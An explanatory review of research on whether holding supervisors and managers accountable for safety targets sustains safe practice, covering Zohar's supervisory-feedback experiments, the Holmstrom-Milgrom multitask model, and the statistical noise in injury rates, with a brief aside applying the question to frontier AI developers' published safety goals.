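# Whether accountability for safety targets sustains safety practice in organisations

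## What safety accountability is and how its effects are studied

Many organisations judge their managers and staff on safety as well as on output and quality. For example, a factory's plant manager might review three figures with a shift supervisor each month: the number of units her crew made, the share with defects, and the number of injuries. The plant's limit for injuries is zero. Good results help her bonus, and she has to explain any bad ones. The injury limit is a safety target, which is a stated safety result or activity, with a level or a date, against which someone judges a person, a team or an organisation.

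Researchers disagree about the long-term effects of accountability for safety targets. Crews may work more safely, or they may just report fewer injuries. Either would lower the number of injuries in the plant manager's records, so those records can't show which has happened.

### What accountability requires

A person is accountable when others expect her to explain her conduct to someone who can reward or penalise it. SAIF's *Accountability*, a guide for supervisors from a workers' compensation insurer in Oregon, lists safety alongside production and quality as things a supervisor answers for. It calls for a specific standard and for consequences that fit the performance. Someone also has to observe the work, or at least its results. If a plant manager never looked at a supervisor's injury figure, or looked and did nothing, the supervisor would have a target but would not be accountable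 for it.

Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015), in the research review *An accountability account*, treat accountability as a person's belief that she could be evaluated, might have to explain herself, and could be rewarded or penalised as a result, even if no evaluation takes place. This belief, called felt accountability, can be much weaker than official accountability. Strahan and Smith, in *Understanding accountability as a feature of organisational culture*, report three surveys of Australian coal-mining employees. In each, roughly a third to a half agreed that poor performance officially has consequences but that little happens in reality.

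Felt responsibility is a person's sense that safety is theirs to look after, whether or not anyone checks. A supervisor who inspects the production line at night, when no manager will hear of it, acts on felt responsibility. Hall and colleagues argue that accountability differs because it requires an outside audience, though some researchers treat responsibility as a part of accountability in which people answer to themselves. Questionnaires do not separate the two clearly. The most common scale for felt accountability has eight statements, and only one directly concerns having to explain oneself, so Hall and colleagues think it mainly measures felt responsibility. This makes it hard to tell which of the two sustains safe practice.

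Blame is narrower than accountability and concerns harm that has already happened. According to fairness theory, as summarised by Hall and colleagues, an audience blames someone when it judges that things would otherwise have gone better, that the person could have acted differently, and that she should have. The supervisor may have to answer for a month in which someone was injured but escape blame if, for instance, a machine guard failed a day after maintenance staff had passed it. SAIF's *Accountability at all levels* acknowledges that many people associate accountability with disciplinary action, but it also includes clear expectations, communication and training.

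### What the numbers measure

Outcome accountability means judging people on results, as the plant manager does with the injury count. Process accountability means judging them on how they did the work or reached the decision. Under process accountability, the plant manager would ask whether the supervisor had the power shut off before a repair, even if nobody was hurt. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, set out the case for each. Defenders of process accountability say that people control their procedures but not their luck, so judging results rewards luck. Defenders of outcome accountability reply that checking procedures becomes a ritual in which staff follow the accepted steps and point to them when things go badly. Most real systems mix the two.

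Laboratory experiments have tended to favour process accountability. People who must justify how they decided search for information more thoroughly and give better-calibrated probabilities. But Patil and colleagues doubt that these benefits carry over to workplaces. In most of the experiments, participants did not know which procedures the evaluator would count as good, so they had to think hard to prepare a defence. A factory writes its procedures down, so workers can defend themselves most easily by following them, whether or not the procedures are good. The experimenters may also have shown the process groups more respect, since they typically promised those groups an interview about their reasoning but offered some outcome groups only a cash bonus.

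The figures on the supervisor's sheet include both lagging and leading indicators. A lagging indicator measures harm that has already happened, usually as an injury rate. That rate depends on which injuries are counted. Under the US reporting rule, an injury counts only if it needs more than basic first aid. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, 2010) used both this rule and a wider definition. A leading indicator measures preventive activity or conditions, such as the number of hazards the crew fixed. SAIF's *Safety accountabilities* lists preventive activities for employers to use in annual appraisals, including weekly safety meetings and inspections.

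A lagging indicator such as an injury count is a poor basis for judging one supervisor, because a single crew has so few injuries that a count of zero is weak evidence about anything she did. Suppose that injuries in her kind of work run at 3 per 100 workers a year. Her crew of twenty would average 0.6 injuries a year, or 0.05 a month. If injuries happen independently, about 95% of months would have none, and the probability of a whole year without one would be about 55%. Halving the injury rate would raise that probability only to about 74%.

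This problem is worse for process safety, the prevention of rare large accidents such as explosions, than for the prevention of everyday injuries, because a plant can run for decades without an explosion while its safety valves rust. ("Process" here means an industrial process and is unrelated to process accountability.)

### How climate reaches behaviour

The crew also learns from how the plant manager reacts, whatever the sheet records. He might thank the supervisor for stopping the line over a loose guard, or complain about the lost units. Safety climate is what a group of workers jointly believe about how much priority safety really has when it conflicts with other goals. Zohar and Luria (2005) treat it as a shared interpretation of policies, procedures and practices, from which people work out what behaviour the organisation wants.

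Neal and Griffin (2002), in *Safety Climate and Safety Behaviour*, modelled how safety climate affects behaviour. In their model, climate, leadership and a worker's own conscientiousness influence the worker's knowledge, skill and motivation, which in turn influence two kinds of behaviour. Workers must both know the safe method and want to use it. Safety compliance is following required procedures, such as wearing protective equipment. Safety participation covers voluntary acts that make the workplace safer without directly protecting the person who does them, such as helping a colleague with a safety problem or raising a concern.

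The evidence for the chain is moderately strong. Neal and Griffin cite two studies in which climate was linked to compliance and participation through knowledge and motivation, one of them Griffin and Neal (2000), *Perceptions of Safety at Work*. In both, workers reported their own behaviour. *Safety Compliance in a Sample of Italian Mechanical Companies* reports that the 2000 paper linked knowledge to compliance but not to participation, whereas Neal and Griffin's own overview reports that the chain extends to both. FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *Perceptions of safety at work*, lists one repeat of the study, by Braunger and colleagues in metal processing, with mixed results. The model largely held, but climate was also linked directly to behaviour. On the last step, from behaviour to harm, Neal and Griffin report that compliance and participation were followed by changes in accidents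 in work groups.

The model does not include accountability as a separate factor. Accountability could affect motivation directly, through the bonus. It could also work through climate, because a manager who asks about safety every month shows that he cares about it. Neither route gives anyone new knowledge unless the monthly talk covers why an injury happened. Neal and Griffin warn that feedback and incentives aimed at compliance may weaken the motivation to participate, so the supervisor's crew might wear their goggles more often but warn each other less.

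An evaluation of an accountability scheme therefore needs to measure both forms of behaviour, safety knowledge, and willingness to act despite unwelcome consequences. Examples of such action include reporting an injury that will worsen the month's injury figure and using stop-work authority, a worker's formal right to halt work they think unsafe.

### What "sustained" can mean

Suppose the monthly review does improve the crew's conduct. The improvement might last as long as the reviews continue. That would be worth having, since people get used to most things managers do, but the crew might still become less careful the week the reviews stopped. A stronger claim is that the better practice continues after the reviews end, presumably because the crew has learned something or has come to care about safety. A habit that lasts through quiet months may also not survive strain, such as a new plant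 manager or a rush order.

These are separate tests, and an organisation may not need to pass all of them. A company that plans to keep its reviews permanently can accept a practice that depends on them, as long as people keep it up when work is rushed. A company that expects its priorities or managers to change needs a practice that would continue without the reviews. Bergman, Payne and colleagues (2014) point out in *The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment* that safety climate also changes over time and that researchers have studied this too little. A good survey result in January therefore does not guarantee a good one in December.

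### What each kind of study can show

The easiest way to study the effects of accountability is to survey people about accountability and safety and correlate their answers. In the largest of Strahan and Smith's surveys, of 2,594 employees at one mining organisation, ratings of accountability correlated at .59 with ratings of safety culture, a broader notion than safety climate that includes attitudes and values. A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Statistically, each rating accounts for about 35% of the variation in the other.

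This is still weak evidence that accountability makes mines safer. Each respondent filled in both scales, and someone who likes their employer will tend to mark both high. Strahan and Smith suggest that both scales may reflect a general view of how well the organisation works. A good safety record may also improve people's opinion of management. Beus found that injury rates predicted safety climate more strongly than climate predicted injury rates. The accountability scale is also broad, and the part closest to accountability as defined here, the belief that consequences really follow, had a much weaker link to safety culture (.23) than clear expectations (.53) or feedback (.52).

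Spacing survey questions out over time helps somewhat. Li, Liu and Yu (2022), in *Dancing in Shackles*, surveyed 294 employees in three waves and linked felt accountability to both better task performance and emotional exhaustion. But they did not assign employees to different levels of accountability, so some other difference between the employees could explain both links.

In a before-and-after comparison, researchers count safe acts or injuries for some months before and after a plant introduces the review. This shows whether the counts changed, but not why. Plants often introduce such measures after a bad spell that would have eased anyway, and new machines or a drop in orders may come in the same month. Comparison with a similar crew that has no review solves much of this problem, but it does not help if the review changes how many injuries are reported. CPWR's *Ensuring Accountability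 at All Levels*, a worksheet for construction firms, says that bonuses based on the number of reported injuries discourage reporting. The resulting drop in reports would look the same as a drop in injuries.

A reversal design adds a step in which the plant stops the review after introducing it, and researchers continue to observe behaviour. If safe acts rise with the review and fall when it stops, coincidence is an unlikely explanation, especially if the cycle repeats. The fall is evidence that the review worked, but it also shows that the effect did not last once the review stopped. If safe acts stay at the higher level, the effect may have lasted, or the review may never have caused the rise, and researchers need a comparison group to distinguish these explanations.

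The strongest design is the randomised field experiment, in which chance decides which crews get the review. Robson, Shannon and colleagues (2001), in their *Guide to Evaluating the Effectiveness of Strategies for Preventing Work Injuries* for the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, urge evaluators to aim for an experiment that measures safety outcomes. Such experiments need many workers. If there are 3 injuries per 100 workers a year, a standard calculation gives about 1,600 workers in each group, followed for a year, for an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the rate. That is about 80 crews like the supervisor's in each group, and more in practice because injuries within a crew tend to share causes. Counting safe acts instead requires far fewer people but assumes that those acts prevent injuries. Even a good trial seldom runs long enough to include a change of manager.

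### Where researchers part

One view is that accountability keeps safe practice going, because organisations put production ahead of safety wherever nobody has to answer for it. A second view is that people with a safety target focus on the number, which distorts the work the target measures. A third is that safe practice lasts when people feel responsible for safety, and that outside checking may support that feeling but may also displace it.

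The evidence comes almost entirely from older industries such as mining, construction, health care and aviation. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now publish dated safety goals. Their position is similar to the supervisor's, except that they set the targets themselves. If dated targets mostly improve the reported numbers, a developer could meet all its goals and be no safer, and outsiders reading the published record could not tell.

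## The view that accountability keeps safety from losing to production

People who think accountability sustains safe practice argue that plant managers can see output more easily than safety. Output is visible every day, but accidents are so rare that a crew can cut corners for a year and still have a clean record. A supervisor whose manager asks only about output therefore has a reason to neglect safety whenever the two conflict, and her figures will seldom show that she did. She need not be careless or cynical to do this, since each small concession helps get an order out and her manager thanks her for getting orders out.

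On this view, managers should ask about safety as regularly as they ask about output, and the answers should have consequences. Dov Zohar, a management researcher at the Technion in Haifa, has given the most detailed explanation of why this might work. He and his colleagues also ran most of the field experiments that test it.

### From the manager's questions to the crew's conduct

Zohar and Luria (2003), in *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior*, begin by asking why careless work is common in routine jobs when nobody wants to be injured. According to US figures they cite, about 40% of work accidents happen because people don't use the protective gear their workplace provides.

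They argue that safe work takes time and effort now, while its benefit usually never shows. At a dairy plant they studied, workers with carts and forklifts were supposed to keep the doors between areas shut. This meant stopping twice at each door, once to open it and once to close it, many times a day, so many of them jammed the doors open. That saved time immediately, whereas the accident that a shut door might have prevented was unlikely on any one trip. People give immediate effects too much weight and tend to assume that rare accidents happen to others. Experience makes this worse, because workers see no benefit from a careful trip but save time with every short cut.

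Zohar and Luria give no formula, but their argument amounts to a comparison. A worker chooses the safe method when

r + p × h > c

where c is the trouble the safe method costs now, p is the chance of injury from the short cut as the worker judges it, h is the harm an injury would do, and r is what the supervisor's reaction is worth to the worker. If p feels close to zero, then r has to outweigh c almost alone. A supervisor can supply r at once and for nothing, by thanking someone for shutting the door or by objecting when they don't. Zohar and Luria cite research in which personal attention and recognition from a superior changed behaviour at work more than material rewards did.

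The supervisor faces a similar choice one level up. Her manager holds her to account for speed and output, and time spent on doors and guards reduces both. She will keep raising safety only if her manager's reaction makes it worthwhile for her. That reaction matters most in busy weeks, when working safely means losing more units.

The crew have to work out what their supervisor really wants. Nearly every company declares that safety comes first, so workers learn little from the declaration. Zohar and Polachek (2014), in *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, argue that workers learn most from situations in which safety and production conflict. If the supervisor has the power shut off before a repair on a quiet Tuesday but not on the afternoon a rush order is due, her crew will remember the repair done with the power on. Because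 they share a supervisor and compare notes, they come to similar conclusions about which conduct she will reward. Those shared conclusions are the safety climate, and workers adjust their behaviour to them.

Surveys support parts of this chain. *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate* (Zohar and Luria, 2005) found that the climate of the whole organisation affected workers' behaviour entirely through the climate of their own group. Groups in the same organisation also differed a good deal, which Zohar and Luria attribute to supervisors' discretion in applying formal procedures. *Climate as a social-cognitive construction of supervisory safety practices* (Zohar and Luria, 2004) found that the climate was better where supervisors' habitual ways of handling situations put safety first. Neither result shows that changing what a supervisor asks about would change what her crew does, which only an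 intervention study could test.

### Three experiments with supervisors

*Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety* (Zohar, 2002) describes an intervention in a metal-processing plant, with 18 work groups taking part and another 18 serving as controls. Researchers repeatedly asked workers about their most recent exchange with their supervisor and calculated how often safety had come up. Supervisors received the figure for their own crew every week. The section managers above them received the same figures and used them to make clear that safety had high priority.

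According to Zohar and Luria's summary, the share of exchanges that concerned safety rose from 9% to an average of 58% in the groups whose supervisors got feedback. Minor injuries fell, and earplug use and climate scores improved. The control groups stayed the same, so a plant-wide change can't explain the difference. The earplug result is a useful check on the injury figures because crews can leave minor injuries unreported.

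Zohar describes the gains as stable after the intervention. By then, however, the section managers had learned to do the interviews themselves so that they could keep giving occasional feedback. The gains therefore lasted under a lighter form of review, and it is unclear whether they would have lasted without any review.

Zohar and Luria repeated the exercise in three plants and made the accountability more explicit. Workers reported on short forms whether they had dealt with their supervisor in the past two hours, and what about. Trained observers recorded unsafe acts on a checklist. Every two weeks, each section manager held a meeting similar to a performance appraisal with each supervisor. The manager told the supervisor how they ranked against the other supervisors, expressed approval or disapproval, asked for the reasons and set a goal for the next two weeks. Senior managers received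 summaries that showed supervisors' conversations alongside their crews' behaviour.

The researchers measured for two months before the feedback began, for the three months it ran and for four months afterwards.

| Plant or section | Workers and supervisors | Share of exchanges about safety, before | Share at end of follow-up | Unsafe behaviour, before | Unsafe behaviour, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
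| Oil refinery: refining | 121 and 13 in the whole plant | 35% | 70% | 20% | near zero |
| Oil refinery: canning and distribution | (as above) | 25% | 65% | 30% | near zero, housekeeping more slowly |
| Bakery products | 248 and 23 | 54% | 68% | 16% | near zero |
| Dairy products | 187 and 13 | 15% | nearly 50% | no average given | nearly 30% |

These changes are large. Safety climate also improved at the refinery, the only site where the researchers measured it. The refinery stood near a big oil storage farm and several chemical plants, and its top managers knew the danger. Their earlier efforts, aimed directly at the workers, had produced no lasting change.

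The study has no control groups, though, and a multinational known for its emphasis on safety had recently become the bakery's majority owner. Zohar and Luria also report strong correlations, from −.57 to −.91, between supervisors' safety talk and unsafe behaviour, but these add little, because two figures will correlate strongly whenever one climbs for months while the other falls, whether or not one causes the other. The better evidence is that three plants with quite different hazards improved soon after the feedback started.

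Supervisors in the refinery and the dairy talked about safety even more after the three months of feedback than during them, and those in the bakery talked about it roughly as often. Zohar and Luria take this as a sign that managers had made safety part of the supervisor's job. But they had told the managers at the start that the new practice was to become normal and that management was responsible for keeping it up, so the accountability probably continued in some form. The research team was also still collecting data from the crews, and four months is a short follow-up. Studies that remove the checking altogether are a better test of whether a habit has formed.

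Of the three plants, the dairy ended with the least talk about safety and the most unsafe behaviour. Its supervisors had little or no safety training, and its managers put less pressure on them than managers did at the other plants. Jammed doors remained the most stubborn problem, at about 40% of observations. This fits the argument that inconvenience discourages safe behaviour, since shutting the doors was the most bothersome task on the list. The general manager had also asked for quality goals alongside the safety goals. Quality and safety improved at about the same rate, so the quality goals did not displace the safety goals. But supervisors talked about quality more than safety throughout, and their crews lapsed less often on quality. The safety goals increased supervisors' attention to safety, but quality still took priority.

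Zohar and Luria told senior managers that the new practices caused no loss of productivity, but they report no figures. This gap matters because the argument is about a conflict between safety and output.

### The randomised trial

Zohar and Polachek ran the most rigorous of these experiments at a company that builds sections for large metal structures. Its manufacturing division had 364 workers in 26 teams. The researchers randomly picked 13 supervisors to receive feedback and 13 to serve as controls. (One of those picked for feedback was about to retire and declined, so they swapped his team with a randomly chosen control team.)

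Research assistants phoned seven to nine workers in each team and asked what had seemed important to the supervisor in their last conversation. The questions covered safety, speed and teamwork. Each supervisor in the feedback group then had two private sessions, six weeks apart and 30 to 45 minutes long. A graduate student with about an hour's training showed the supervisor a bar chart of the team's answers, with the average of the other supervisors for comparison, and asked the supervisor to set a goal for each bar. The project aimed to have supervisors bring safety into conversations about production. For example, a supervisor discussing a deadline would mention the safety rule that mattered most for that job, rather than add a general reminder to be careful.

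Within weeks, the supervisors changed what they talked about. Workers completed questionnaires six to eight weeks before the 12-week intervention and again six to eight weeks after it. Two outside safety consultants, who didn't know which teams had received the feedback, inspected every team's work area at about the same times.

| Measure (range of the scale) | Feedback teams, before and after | Control teams, before and after |
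|---|---|---|
| Importance of safety in the supervisor's messages (1–3) | 1.84 → 2.78 | 1.68 → 1.89 |
| Importance of speed in the supervisor's messages (1–3) | 2.27 → 1.41 | 2.38 → 2.32 |
| Safety climate (1–5) | 3.32 → 3.93 | 3.19 → 3.29 |
| Safety behaviour, by workers' own account (1–5) | 2.81 → 3.20 | 2.75 → 2.93 |
| Workload, as workers felt it (1–5) | 2.75 → 2.37 | 2.73 → 2.64 |
| Teamwork (1–5) | 2.92 → 3.44 | 2.67 → 2.71 |
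| Outside safety inspection (1–10) | 6.01 → 7.79 | 6.23 → 6.09 |

The inspection scores are the most convincing result. Teams with feedback gained about 1.9 points more than the controls on a 10-point scale, and the workers didn't do the scoring, so a wish to please the researchers can't explain the difference. The gain in safety behaviour was smaller, about 0.2 points more than the controls on a five-point scale. Control teams also improved somewhat, perhaps because their workers took the phone calls too and knew about the project. Zohar and Polachek combined compliance and participation into one score, so their result doesn't show whether workers volunteered more or only followed more rules.

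The researchers didn't measure output, so it is unclear whether it changed. Supervisors stressed speed much less, and workers felt their workload was lighter. The plant may have produced as much as before, with less rush and better coordination, or it may have produced less. Zohar and Polachek mention that the company was under heavy work demands at the time, so the supervisors weren't talking about safety just because work was slow.

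Teamwork improved by nearly half a point more than in the control teams. Supervisors also received feedback on their teamwork messages, so it would be wrong to count this improvement as a side benefit of attention to safety. The published figures for those messages contain an error, because three of the four averages are below 1, the lowest score a worker could give. The teamwork result in the table comes from a separate questionnaire, so the error may not affect it.

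The researchers had planned to measure everything again a year later, but had to cancel when the company changed owners. They say that casual conversations with participants suggested the effect had lasted for at least some of them, but this is too little evidence to rely on.

This trial has a more basic limitation as evidence for accountability. The researchers promised supervisors that their feedback would stay private, and management never saw it, so no one could reward or penalise a supervisor for what the charts showed. The trial supports the lower half of Zohar's chain, in which the supervisor's daily talk affects the climate and the crew's conduct. The upper half, in which a manager's demands keep the supervisor talking about safety, rests on the two earlier and weaker experiments.

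### Evidence from outside Zohar's group

Cooper, in *The Impact of Management's Commitment on Employee Behavior* (2006), studied managers higher up the hierarchy. He followed about 275 employees and some contractors at a nickel refinery for 93 weeks, during three rounds of a programme in which workers observed one another and set their own safety goals. Cooper works for a consultancy that sells such programmes. Each week, senior and middle managers used a checklist to record what they had done to support safety, such as joining an observation or approving money for an improvement. Workers who acted as observers rated the support they got from front-line managers.

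Safe behaviour rose from 56.5% of observations at the start to about 93% in the last round. The rate of lost-time injuries fell from 2.54 per 200,000 hours in 2000 to 0.45 in 2001 and then to zero. For a workforce of that size, this means roughly seven injuries in 2000 and one in 2001. Cooper calculates that support from senior and middle managers together accounted for about 35% of the variation in safe behaviour.

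Cooper considers this compelling evidence of managers' influence, but it is weaker than that. The refinery had no comparison group, and managers may have found it easier to join in during weeks when things were going well. The link between senior managers' support and safe work was also strongly positive in the first and third rounds (.70 and .78) but clearly negative in the second (−.57). Cooper suggests that managers' influence varies over time, but he doesn't explain why more support went with less safe work for 31 weeks.

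His results also fit Zohar's chain only loosely. Zohar would expect the immediate supervisor to matter most, but workers' behaviour was more closely tied to senior managers' support than to front-line managers' support (.52 against .20). This may be because the crews at this refinery largely managed themselves. The comparison is rough, because the senior managers scored themselves and the front-line managers did not.

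Cooper's most relevant observation is about middle managers. The programme set them no goals for supporting safety, and they were also responsible for output, quality, welfare and administration. Senior managers reported more support in each round, rising from 64% of the checklist to 76%, while middle managers stayed at about 58 or 59% for nearly two years. Cooper thinks middle managers did the minimum on safety because of their competing goals, and that a lack of accountability for unsupportive conduct made this worse. The company later made managers accountable for supporting the programme. This is what the view predicts, but Cooper gives no figures for middle managers after the change, so his explanation remains unconfirmed.

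Hospitals and care homes are a harder test for a theory developed in factories. In *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention*, Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn (2018) worked with five Dutch health-care organisations on the safety of staff rather than patients. Four of the five chose the participating teams at random. Over six months, senior managers visited teams to talk about health and safety, supervisors had three half-day sessions of leadership training, and staff discussed safety norms online and then in team meetings. Of the 1,323 employees invited, 520 completed surveys both before and after the intervention.

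The effects were small. Safety climate rose from 3.41 to 3.46 on a five-point scale in the teams that took part and fell from 3.36 to 3.28 in the control teams, and that fall accounts for more than half of the difference. Participation improved relative to the controls but compliance did not. The supervisors' training had no detectable effect on how committed to safety their staff believed them to be. Safety knowledge and motivation did not improve either, which fits poorly with Neal and Griffin's model, in which climate changes behaviour through knowledge and motivation.

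The Dutch programme offered plenty of attention from above but didn't judge any supervisor on safety, and it achieved much less than Zohar's did. The settings differ in too many ways to conclude that accountability explains the gap. Workers' visibility may be one difference, since *The effect of workers' visibility on effectiveness of intervention programs* argues that supervisors have less incentive to talk about safety with workers they can't easily see. Bronkhorst and colleagues make a similar point about health care, where nurses increasingly manage themselves and take their cues from one another. A home-care nurse may go days without seeing a supervisor.

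McSween's *The Role of Supervisors in Behavioral Safety Observations* describes 18 work groups at Chevron gas plants in Canada, where the company asked staff and supervisors to carry out two safety observations a month. In groups whose supervisors did nearly all of theirs, 70% of staff did observations in a given month. The figure was 52% where supervisors did about half and 42% where they did almost none. This fits the idea that people copy what their supervisor treats as important. However, most of the groups with active supervisors had also joined the programme early, so they may have been keener to begin with. Some groups also did well without their supervisor, including one in which 98% of staff took part.

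### How much of this is accountability?

Most of these studies combined accountability with other measures. Zohar and Luria's supervisors received personal feedback, a ranking, a goal, their manager's approval or disapproval and regular visits from researchers, all in the same three months. Any of these might have caused the results. None of the experiments isolated accountability by giving every supervisor the same feedback and letting managers see and act on it in only half the cases.

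The private feedback in Zohar and Polachek's trial comes closest to separating the parts of accountability, and it counts against the view. Supervisors changed their conversations and conditions on the shop floor improved, although managers couldn't see the supervisors' scores. So a manager's judgement isn't necessary for a gain over a few months. Those who favour accountability can reasonably reply that private feedback would fade after a busy season or two, and that only a manager who keeps asking can prevent this. But that is a prediction about the long run, for which these studies provide the least evidence.

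Attention is probably not the whole explanation either. McSween describes an experiment by Judith Komaki and colleagues with mail sorters in a post office. In one group the supervisor watched the work, in a second he gave feedback without watching, and in a third he did both. The sorters in the third group were the most accurate and spoke more warmly of their supervision. The experiment measured accuracy rather than safety, but the result suggests that a manager's questions do more good when they are based on what the manager has seen.

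The objection that the evidence comes from few places and few people is partly right. Zohar is an author of all three experiments, which cover five plants. *Effects of a Workplace Intervention Targeting Psychosocial Risk Factors* notes that little is known about interventions to improve safety communication apart from the work of Zohar and his colleagues. But others have tried the method. EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety at work, describes a Danish study that used it on construction sites, where production usually came before safety in daily talk. Bronkhorst and colleagues count that study among those in which coaching and feedback changed what workers heard from their supervisors. There is also survey evidence from unrelated workplaces. In *An updated analysis of safety climate and downstream outcomes*, which covers more than 17,000 US firefighters, each extra point on a scale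 of supervisors' support for safety was associated with 5% lower odds of a reported injury in the past year. But Beus's results on climate and injuries suggest that people who have been hurt may also think less of their supervisors.

Two findings are supported well enough to build on. The first is that supervisors who learn how seldom they mention safety soon mention it more. This happened in all five of Zohar's plants, and in two of them the increase was measured against a comparison group. The second is that when supervisors mention safety more, their crews come to believe it has higher priority and work in safer conditions, for at least some weeks or months. This finding rests mainly on two controlled experiments, but one was randomised and used independent inspectors. The evidence that managers must hold supervisors to account for this to happen is much weaker, and it is still unknown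 whether output suffers.

Even where the method works, it may not be the best use of a manager's effort. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies and found modest effects, over short follow-ups, for programmes that try to improve safety climate through feedback or leadership training. Engineering changes, such as machine guards or the removal of a hazard, prevented more injuries, especially when they worked without anyone having to decide to use them, as a self-closing door does.

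The two approaches can help each other if asking about safety leads supervisors to look at the work. During an observation at one of the Canadian gas plants, a supervisor stopped a worker who was standing on a bar the crew had fitted to a short wrench for extra leverage. Because observations there carried no threat of discipline, the crew showed him how they normally did the job. He realised he had been turning down their requests for wrenches with longer handles, and he approved the purchase.

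## The view that safety targets distort the work they measure

The supervisor at the gas plant found out about the wrenches because his crew risked nothing by showing him. If the company had counted unsafe acts against them, they would have had good reason to put the bar away before he arrived. Critics of safety targets think this is a risk whenever a number carries consequences. Managers get a better number, but they learn less about the work and may make it more dangerous.

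Critics make three independent arguments. People may neglect the unmeasured parts of safety to do well on the measured ones. The safety figure may mostly reflect luck, so that people are praised or blamed almost at random. And a company may honestly improve the figure yet miss its worst danger, because the figure measures something else.

### Effort moves to what earns a reward

The argument about effort comes from economics. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modelled an employee some of whose tasks the employer cannot measure. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, so they preferred a fixed salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom worked out the conditions under which a fixed salary would be better.

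The same reasoning applies to the factory supervisor with the injury limit. Suppose she spends m hours a week on work that lowers the injury count, such as checking gloves and clearing wet floors. She spends another u hours on safety work that hardly affects the count, such as chasing the repair of a corroded valve. Her pay is

pay = b + a × x

where b is her base pay, x is the measured result, which depends on m and on luck, and a is the reward for each unit of that result. The reward need not be money. It could equally be the plant manager's approval.

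The hours also cost her effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that she will do some work without any reward, because people get some satisfaction from their jobs. Beyond that point each hour is a burden. An hour on one task also makes an hour on the other more of a burden, since her time and energy are limited. An invented cost function with these properties is

cost = ½m² + ½u² + ½mu − 6(m + u)

She adds hours to each kind of work until one more would cost her as much as it earns. An extra hour of measured work earns a, and an extra hour of unmeasured work earns nothing, so she settles where

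m + ½u − 6 = a

u + ½m − 6 = 0

The second equation gives u = 6 − ½m, so she does one hour less of the unmeasured work for every two hours she adds to the measured work.

| Reward (a) | Hours on measured safety work | Hours on unmeasured safety work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 |

She does more safety work in total as the reward rises, and anyone watching her would think she had become more committed. But the plant becomes safer only if the added hours prevent more injury than the lost hours would have. A reward of 3 adds four hours of measured work and removes two hours of unmeasured work, so it makes the plant less safe if an hour on the valve prevents more than twice as much injury as an hour on gloves and floors.

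Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a general formula for the best reward when the employer can't measure the second task at all:

a = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + r × s² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what an extra hour of measured and unmeasured work is worth to the company. C₁₂ is how much an hour on one task adds to the burden of an hour on the other, and C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each task becomes a burden by itself. The first bracket is the value of an extra measured hour minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. In the supervisor's case C₁₂/C₂₂ is ½, so the best reward falls to zero when an unmeasured hour is worth twice a measured one. In the second bracket, r is how much she dislikes uncertain pay and s² is the amount of luck in the measure, so the reward should be weaker when luck plays a larger part.

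The result is stronger if an hour on either task tires her equally. She then spends all her hours on the measured task if it carries any reward, because the other task earns her nothing extra. If the unmeasured task is also essential, so that the whole job is worthless without it, the best reward for the measured task is zero, even if uncertain pay doesn't bother her at all. On a fixed salary she will work the hours she doesn't mind working and divide them as her manager asks. Looking after a plant's relief valves comes close to being essential in this sense.

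This argument assumes that the tasks compete. But a supervisor who walks the line to check gloves may also hear about the valve, in which case rewarding the first task produces more of the second. (In the formula, C₁₂ would be negative.) At the dairy plant that Zohar and Luria studied, quality and safety both improved after managers set goals for them, although this is an easier case because the researchers measured both. A manager who asks for reasons can also learn about work that the figure misses, whereas pay at a fixed rate depends only on the figure.

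Supporters of safety targets can also use Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. If a plant rewards only output, safety is neglected. In the model, the plant can correct this by rewarding safety or by weakening the reward for output. A safety target is a way of rewarding safety, but it protects only the part of safety that it measures.

They also suggest splitting the work into two jobs, one with the easily measured tasks and strong incentives, the other with the hard-to-measure tasks and weak incentives. Under some extra assumptions, this is the best arrangement for the employer. In a factory, it could mean making an inspector responsible for the valves and basing the inspector's pay on neither output nor the injury count.

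The model shows that this distortion is possible, but it is harder to show that it happens. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence that employers act as if they knew the danger. For instance, managers of company-owned fast-food restaurants typically had no explicit incentives based on sales or profit, perhaps because strong ones would tempt them to let the restaurant deteriorate. This evidence is about how firms pay people and doesn't show that a safety target has drawn anyone away from other safety work. The best evidence for that comes from accident investigations.

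### How much of an injury rate is luck

US employers calculate their injury rate as

rate = recordable injuries × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

The rate is roughly the number of injuries per 100 full-time workers per year, because 100 people who each work 2,000 hours a year work 200,000 hours in total. A firm with 3 recordable injuries in 350,000 hours has a rate of 1.71. Firms often publish the rate to two decimal places, although it is rarely precise enough to justify even one.

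A plant with 100 full-time workers and a true rate of 2 would average two injuries a year if nothing changed. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare and independent events, gives the probability of k injuries in a year as e⁻² × 2ᵏ ÷ k!. The plant would record no injuries in about 14% of years, one in 27%, two in 27%, three in 18%, and four or more in 14%. Its managers could therefore celebrate a year with no injuries and call a crisis meeting over the next year's count, even if the way people work had not changed.

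Managers could also wrongly conclude from the injury count that reprimands work and praise backfires, when neither had any effect. After a year with four or more injuries, there is an 86% chance of fewer than four the next year, so a manager who reprimands the supervisors after a bad year will usually see an improvement. A manager who praises them after a year with no injuries will usually see the count rise, because the chance of at least one injury the next year is also 86%.

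Comparing plants has the same problem. If a company owned ten such plants, all equally safe, at least one would have no injuries in about three years out of four. At least one would have four or more injuries about as often. In most years the company would seem to have a model plant and a problem plant, but which plants these were would keep changing.

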